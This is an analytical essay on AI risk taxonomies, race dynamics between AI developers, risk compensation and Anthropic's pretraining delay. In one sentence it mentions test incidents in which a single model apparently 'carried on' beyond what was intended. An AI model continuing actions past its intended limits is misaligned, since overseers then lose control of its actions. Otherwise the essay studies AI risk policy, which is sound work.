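Perhaps this asks too much of a taxonomy. A checklist can remind people of things they might forget without explaining anything. Somebody packing for a trip can write "passport" and "storm forecast" on the same list. One is an object and the other concerns the weather over half a continent, but that doesn't matter because nobody adds the items up.

Many taxonomies are checklists in this sense. Slattery and colleagues recommend that developers use the repository's 24 subdomains as a checklist when reviewing a design, and they state that the repository does not capture the likelihood or severity of risks, or interactions between them. Chin also assigns no probabilities. Singer's argument is not an objection to a list that makes no claims about how its entries are related.

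Singer quoted McClosky's complaint that a scheme is of limited use if it doesn't specify how its variables are related. Slattery and colleagues make a similar but milder point, noting that most AI risk taxonomies describe risks without explaining them.

The checklist defence and McClosky's criticism share the premise that a list of categories explains nothing by itself. The disagreement is over whether this matters, which depends on what the list is for. McClosky was discussing a research tool whose users wanted to know why governments act as they do, whereas a developer can use a list to avoid overlooking privacy without needing a theory of privacy.

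But mixed levels can cause problems even in a checklist, because somebody has to act on each item. An engineer in a design review can test whether an AI system performs reliably. Neither the engineer nor the company acting alone can do much about competitive dynamics, which is on the same list, so somebody will probably write a sentence about it and tick the box. An entry at the system level needs a different owner, such as a regulator or a group of companies, and a list without levels doesn't show this.

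Most taxonomies are also incomplete as checklists. Those in the MIT repository cover an average of eight of its 24 subdomains, and only 7 per cent include risks from interactions between AI systems. These gaps probably weaken a checklist more than any confusion of levels does.

The defence fails once people use the list to set priorities, because ranking two entries requires a common measure, and that requires some account of how each leads to harm.

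### Races as amplifiers

One remedy is to stop treating competition as a category of its own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* has three main categories: misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. It treats race dynamics, accidents, corporate indifference and coordination failures as "risk amplifiers", which make risks in every category more likely and more severe. Arda describes a similar model by Clare, in which misalignment, misuse and systemic risks arise at successive stages of AI development and competitive pressure raises the risk at every stage.

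This changes the arithmetic. Suppose that, without a race, the chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent from misuse and 1 per cent from misalignment, with no overlap, and that a race doubles both. (These figures are invented as well.) The total is then

2 × (2% + 1%) = 6%

Ending the race would remove 3 percentage points, but the doubled figures for misuse and misalignment already include those points. An analyst who listed 4 per cent for misuse, 2 per cent for misalignment and 3 per cent for the race would get a total of 9 per cent and count the effect of competition twice.

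The multiplier still has to be estimated. Competition might triple one risk and leave another unchanged, and only a study of how companies respond to rivals could show which risks it raises. Treating accidents as amplifiers is also odd, because an accident can be the catastrophe itself. But the scheme at least makes clear that a race and an attack are different kinds of entry.

### Coding each risk on separate dimensions

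Chin goes further and replaces the single heading with seven codes for each risk:

- intent: whether anyone means to cause the harm
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful
- entity: whether humans, AI or both are responsible
- polarity: whether one agent is involved or several
- linearity: whether the causal path is direct or includes feedback and cascades
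- reach: whether the harm stays with those involved or spreads to others
- order: whether the harm is a direct effect of AI or a consequence of such an effect

This separates several ideas that are all called "systemic". The AI Act's meaning is mainly about reach, and Chin's is about linearity. A risk from several interacting agents need not have either feature. An analyst can also record that a harm is unintentional without deciding whether it is "structural".

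Three of the codes clearly help in choosing a remedy. For intentional harms, Chin suggests that developers check who their customers are. For harms involving several agents, Chin suggests mapping how the agents interact. For harms that follow a non-linear path, Chin recommends safety engineering methods that examine a whole system instead of one component at a time.

The codes are hard to apply. They allow 192 combinations, and Chin tries them on six risks. Of the 42 entries in the summary table, nine are "variable", including three of the seven for environmental risk and three for geopolitical risk. For gradual loss of control, in which people slowly hand over more and more to AI, competency and order are both "variable" in the text but "competent" and "first-order" in the table.

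Another entry seems wrong by Chin's own definition. Chin codes biological and other weapons of mass destruction as harms with an internal reach, meaning that they mostly affect those directly involved, but most victims of an engineered pandemic would have had nothing to do with it. Chin admits that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and these cases suggest that the coding is too.

The seven dimensions also leave out the two questions in the table at the start of this section. The entity code distinguishes humans from AI, as the MIT code does, but not a person from a state. Two trading programs and two nuclear powers get the same polarity code, since both involve multiple agents. It would be easy enough to add one code for the level of the cause and another for the level of what is being explained.

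An analyst would still have to decide what to explain before coding an incident. In Anthropic's incidents, each run involved one copy of a model working by itself, so "single agent" is the right code for explaining why the model carried on, but not for explaining why the test was connected, since that took two organisations. Two analysts explaining different things could therefore code the same incident differently without either making a mistake.

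McClosky's complaint also applies here, perhaps more strongly. Seven or nine codes describe a risk better than one heading, but they do not explain how the risk's features are related. For example, a table that lists geopolitical risk as "unintentional", "non-linear" and "second-order" gives no reason to expect a war.

Chin's other method comes closer to what McClosky and Singer wanted. For each risk, Chin traces the steps from a hazard to a harm. The steps for biological weapons are fairly specific: a developer releases a tool for designing biological agents, a malicious person uses it to help design and produce a pathogen, and the pathogen escapes or that person releases it. Each step is a claim people can dispute and a point where they can intervene.

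The path for geopolitical risk is much vaguer. In it, an AI race raises tension between states, and the tension leads to war. Under "event", the step that should connect the two, Chin writes that it "could be triggered by any event". That may well be true, but it doesn't explain how a condition shared by all the states leads to a decision by one of them.

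## Whether safer AI developers add up to a safer world

The claim that the world would be safer if every AI developer became safer is a cross-level inference, because the evidence is about single developers and the conclusion is about all of them together. The claim seems obvious, and anyone who promotes better safety methods as a way to reduce the total risk from AI relies on it.

Suppose there are two developers, each with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, independently of the other. (These figures are invented, like those in the later examples.) The chance of at least one disaster is

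1 − 0.9² = 19%

If better safety methods halve each developer's risk, the total falls to

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

But the developers may decide that they can now afford to move faster. If they speed up until each has a 15 per cent risk, the total becomes

1 − 0.85² = 27.75%

and the world is in more danger than before anybody improved the methods.

Adding up the developers' risks was correct, and the total rose because both developers ended up riskier than they began. The mistake was to assume that a developer with better methods is safer, which is true only if it keeps working much as before.

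Every developer can become safer without the world becoming safer. If safety methods cut each developer's risk of causing a disaster to 5 per cent but also lead three more companies to join the two already building AI, the chance that at least one of the five causes a disaster is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 per cent.

The total risk also depends on whether developers fail together. Suppose two developers use the same testing tool, so there is a 10 per cent chance that both cause a disaster and a 90 per cent chance that neither does. Each then builds a better tool of its own, which lowers its risk to 8 per cent but makes its failures independent of the other's. The chance of at least one disaster rises from 10 to 15.4 per cent, although the expected number of disasters falls from 0.2 to 0.16. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the world could survive a single disaster.

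To get from better methods to a safer world, then, an analyst needs at least these premises:

1. Developers with better methods do not use them as a reason to hurry or take fewer precautions.
2. Their rivals do not respond by taking more risks either.
3. Few new developers join in.
4. The developers' failures are about as likely to coincide as before.
5. Their AI systems do not cause harm by reacting to each other.

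The first two are the most doubtful, because companies and governments respond to incentives. Two formal models show how these premises can fail.

### Teams racing to be first

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and some maximum μ, then chooses its level of precaution s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so the total risk is the winner's risk, not the sum of all the teams' risks.

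A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own precautions. If there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the chance of disaster is

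1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least as large as en. When μ is small, skill matters little and a team can gain a lot by cutting corners. When n is large, each team is unlikely to win, so it has little reason to worry about how dangerous its AI would be if it did.

With μ set at 1.5, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
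|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal to who wins. In that case, the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

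The technology is the same throughout the table, but the risk ranges from 0 to 75 per cent depending on how many rivals there are, how much they dislike each other and what they know.

The model has no term for better safety methods, so I add one here that is not in the paper. Suppose a new method multiplies the chance of disaster by k at every level of precautions, so that the winner's risk is k(1 − s). For two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, with e and μ both equal to 1, the equilibrium risk is 1 − k/2 if k is at least two thirds, and k if k is smaller.

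| Danger at any given level of precautions (k) | Precautions the teams choose (s) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the old method) | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 25% |

The new method makes skipping precautions less dangerous, so both teams skip more of them, and neither gains an advantage over the other. Once they have no precautions left to abandon, further improvements do reduce the risk, but a method that halves the danger only returns the risk to its original level.

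### States that can wait

In the first model, somebody always builds the AI. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), the competitors can wait. Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage, and each learns more about the technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, at a higher risk of disaster. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy the technology with no risk, so states have a reason to wait.

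If there is a disaster, each state loses 1. Otherwise the winner of the race loses nothing and the other state loses e, which again measures enmity and lies between 0 and 1. Each state would therefore rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

In one of the draft's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. The states' behavior depends on how dangerous the most powerful version of the technology is each time someone deploys it. Where several equilibria are possible, Stafford and colleagues consider the safest one.

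| Risk from each full deployment | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they can |
| About 17% to 20% | The state that is behind waits, but both deploy fully if it catches up |
| Above about 20% | Both wait while one is ahead, and deploy a weaker version if they draw level |

If engineers reduced the risk of a full deployment from 21 to 16 per cent, both states would therefore lose their reasons for restraint. With the draft's other settings unchanged, the chance that the race ends in disaster would rise from about 4 to about 17 per cent.

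Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Their real-world example is fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers have held back from fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. Somewhat safer weapons might reduce that fear enough for governments to use them. Further improvements reliably reduce the overall risk only once the technology is so safe that both states already deploy it fully at every stage. The same holds in the extension of the first model, where safety methods start to help once there is no caution left for them to displace.

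Stafford and colleagues prove a version of this for states that are level with each other, provided that the weaker version works moderately well and is safe enough when a state understands it. Their calculations suggest that it also holds over a wide range of settings when one state is ahead. It holds even if a disaster harms only the state that causes it. But the result covers only some settings, so it doesn't establish that safety research backfires in general.

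Enmity never lowers the overall risk, but it makes safety improvements more likely to help. Bitter enemies are more willing than mild rivals to use the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer changes their behaviour less.

The danger also depends on the gap between the two states. When enmity is high and the lagging state's older technology works fairly well, that state risks deploying it early. Catching up would let it get the same performance more safely, so a close race is less dangerous than an uneven one. When enmity is moderate or the older technology is poor, the lagging state waits, and the danger grows as it catches up.

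### Evidence about racers

Real developers may not calculate like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Their choices depended on their opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the results.

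This is good evidence against the second premise, that rivals don't respond to each other. It has less bearing on the first, because falling behind is not the same as getting a safer technology. And people playing a game have less to lose than a company's board.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, also describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. The signatories were asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of AI development, so they had a reason to stress the pressure, but they are also well placed to know about it.

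Others doubt that the incentives are as bad as they look. Advocates of racing to artificial general intelligence tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the benefits of racing may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, restraint could be in a developer's own interest. They accept that racing sacrifices some safety for speed, but they dispute the payoffs that are supposed to justify it.

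### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its rivals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei gives the main reasons as better security for the model's weights and better alignment.

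In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Six weeks is the delay to one training run, while two to three days is the estimated delay to the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland specifies that Anthropic's research and development continues in the meantime, so much of the gap between the two figures could exist even if Anthropic were the only AI developer in the world. The gap is therefore not evidence that rivals cancel out one company's caution.

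Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126.

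The fourteen-day waiting period matters more than the six-week training delay because it applies to every new model and slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research. The training delay happens once, and researchers can keep using their existing models in the meantime. But Gould and Bostock point out that researchers can also use the best model already in service during the waiting period, and that model is only slightly behind the new one.

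These figures don't measure what Anthropic said it wanted from the training delay. If the company spends the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, the risk could fall a good deal even though dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day.

Race models differ on how rivals will respond. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where all capabilities are known, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by e, up to a maximum. Below that maximum, halving the lead halves the precautions. This fits Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a rival that catches up might become more or less cautious, depending on how hostile it is and how well its older technology works.

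One commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another, RogerDearnaley, explained why a company that fears disaster might still refuse to stop altogether. Suppose things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if this company builds the most advanced AI, but only a 60 per cent chance if anyone else does. By stopping, the company would reduce the risk from its own AI to zero but double the world's risk from 20 to 40 per cent.

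That argument assumes, like Armstrong and colleagues' model, that only the winner's AI matters. If every developer could cause a disaster, a company that stopped developing AI would remove one source of danger. The argument also relies on the company's own estimate of how careful it is, and its rivals may disagree with that estimate.

### Systems that react to each other

Even if no developer changes its behaviour, AI systems may respond to each other. Stafford and colleagues cite a 2018 warning by Price, Walker and Wiley about "flash wars". If two hostile countries each use automated systems to analyse the other's intentions, the systems could interact in unexpected ways, as trading algorithms have done in stock market crashes.

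Imagine that each country has an AI adviser that watches the other. When the other country is calm, an adviser raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of weeks. If the two advisers' errors were independent, both countries would be on alert by mistake in one week in 10,000. But an adviser should take a rival's alert seriously, so suppose that whenever one country goes on alert, the other's adviser recommends the same 60 per cent of the time. Both are then on alert by mistake in

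0.01² + 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.6 = 1.2%

of weeks, about 120 times as often.

This can happen even if neither adviser is faulty. A developer who tested one adviser against a calm opponent would measure the 1 per cent accurately but learn nothing about the 60 per cent.

Making each adviser safer still helps. If both halve their false alarms to 0.5 per cent, the joint figure falls to 0.6 per cent. It falls further, to 0.2 per cent, if they keep the old rate of false alarms but follow a rival's alert only 10 per cent of the time. But an adviser that rarely follows a rival's alert might miss a real attack, so neither government is likely to want one unless the other uses one too.

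### When safety does add up

The inference from safer developers to a safer world works well when developers' risks are independent and their behaviour is stable. For example, a bug fix should reduce the total risk if it costs nothing, doesn't speed up the product's release and doesn't lead anyone to use the product more recklessly.

How much a new safety method lowers the total risk depends on which developers adopt it. Suppose that nine developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a tenth has a 20 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 26.9 per cent. Halving the risk of all nine careful developers lowers it to 23.5 per cent, while halving only the tenth developer's risk lowers it to 17.8 per cent. This matters because the most careless developers may be the least interested in new safety methods. *Superintelligence and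 the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety.

Developers can also respond to each other helpfully, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and good practices help Anthropic recruit. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

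This claim comes from a chief executive with an obvious interest in the answer, but the mechanism is plausible. It would make the second premise stronger than the inference needs, because rivals would take fewer risks and the inference requires only that they not take more.

Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over others' practices but also speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low to make this trade-off worthwhile.

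If the first of the two developers from the start of this section halves its risk from 10 to 5 per cent and the second's risk stays the same, the total risk falls from 19 to 14.5 per cent. If the second copies the first, the total falls to 9.75 per cent. But if the second feels pressed and hurries until its own risk is 15 per cent, the total rises to 19.25 per cent, slightly worse than before. Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree partly about which of these responses is more common, and a safety evaluation of Anthropic alone could not settle that question.

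Rivals may also be able to bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the lagging side agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes reduce the risk without anybody to enforce it, because both sides benefit from keeping to it.
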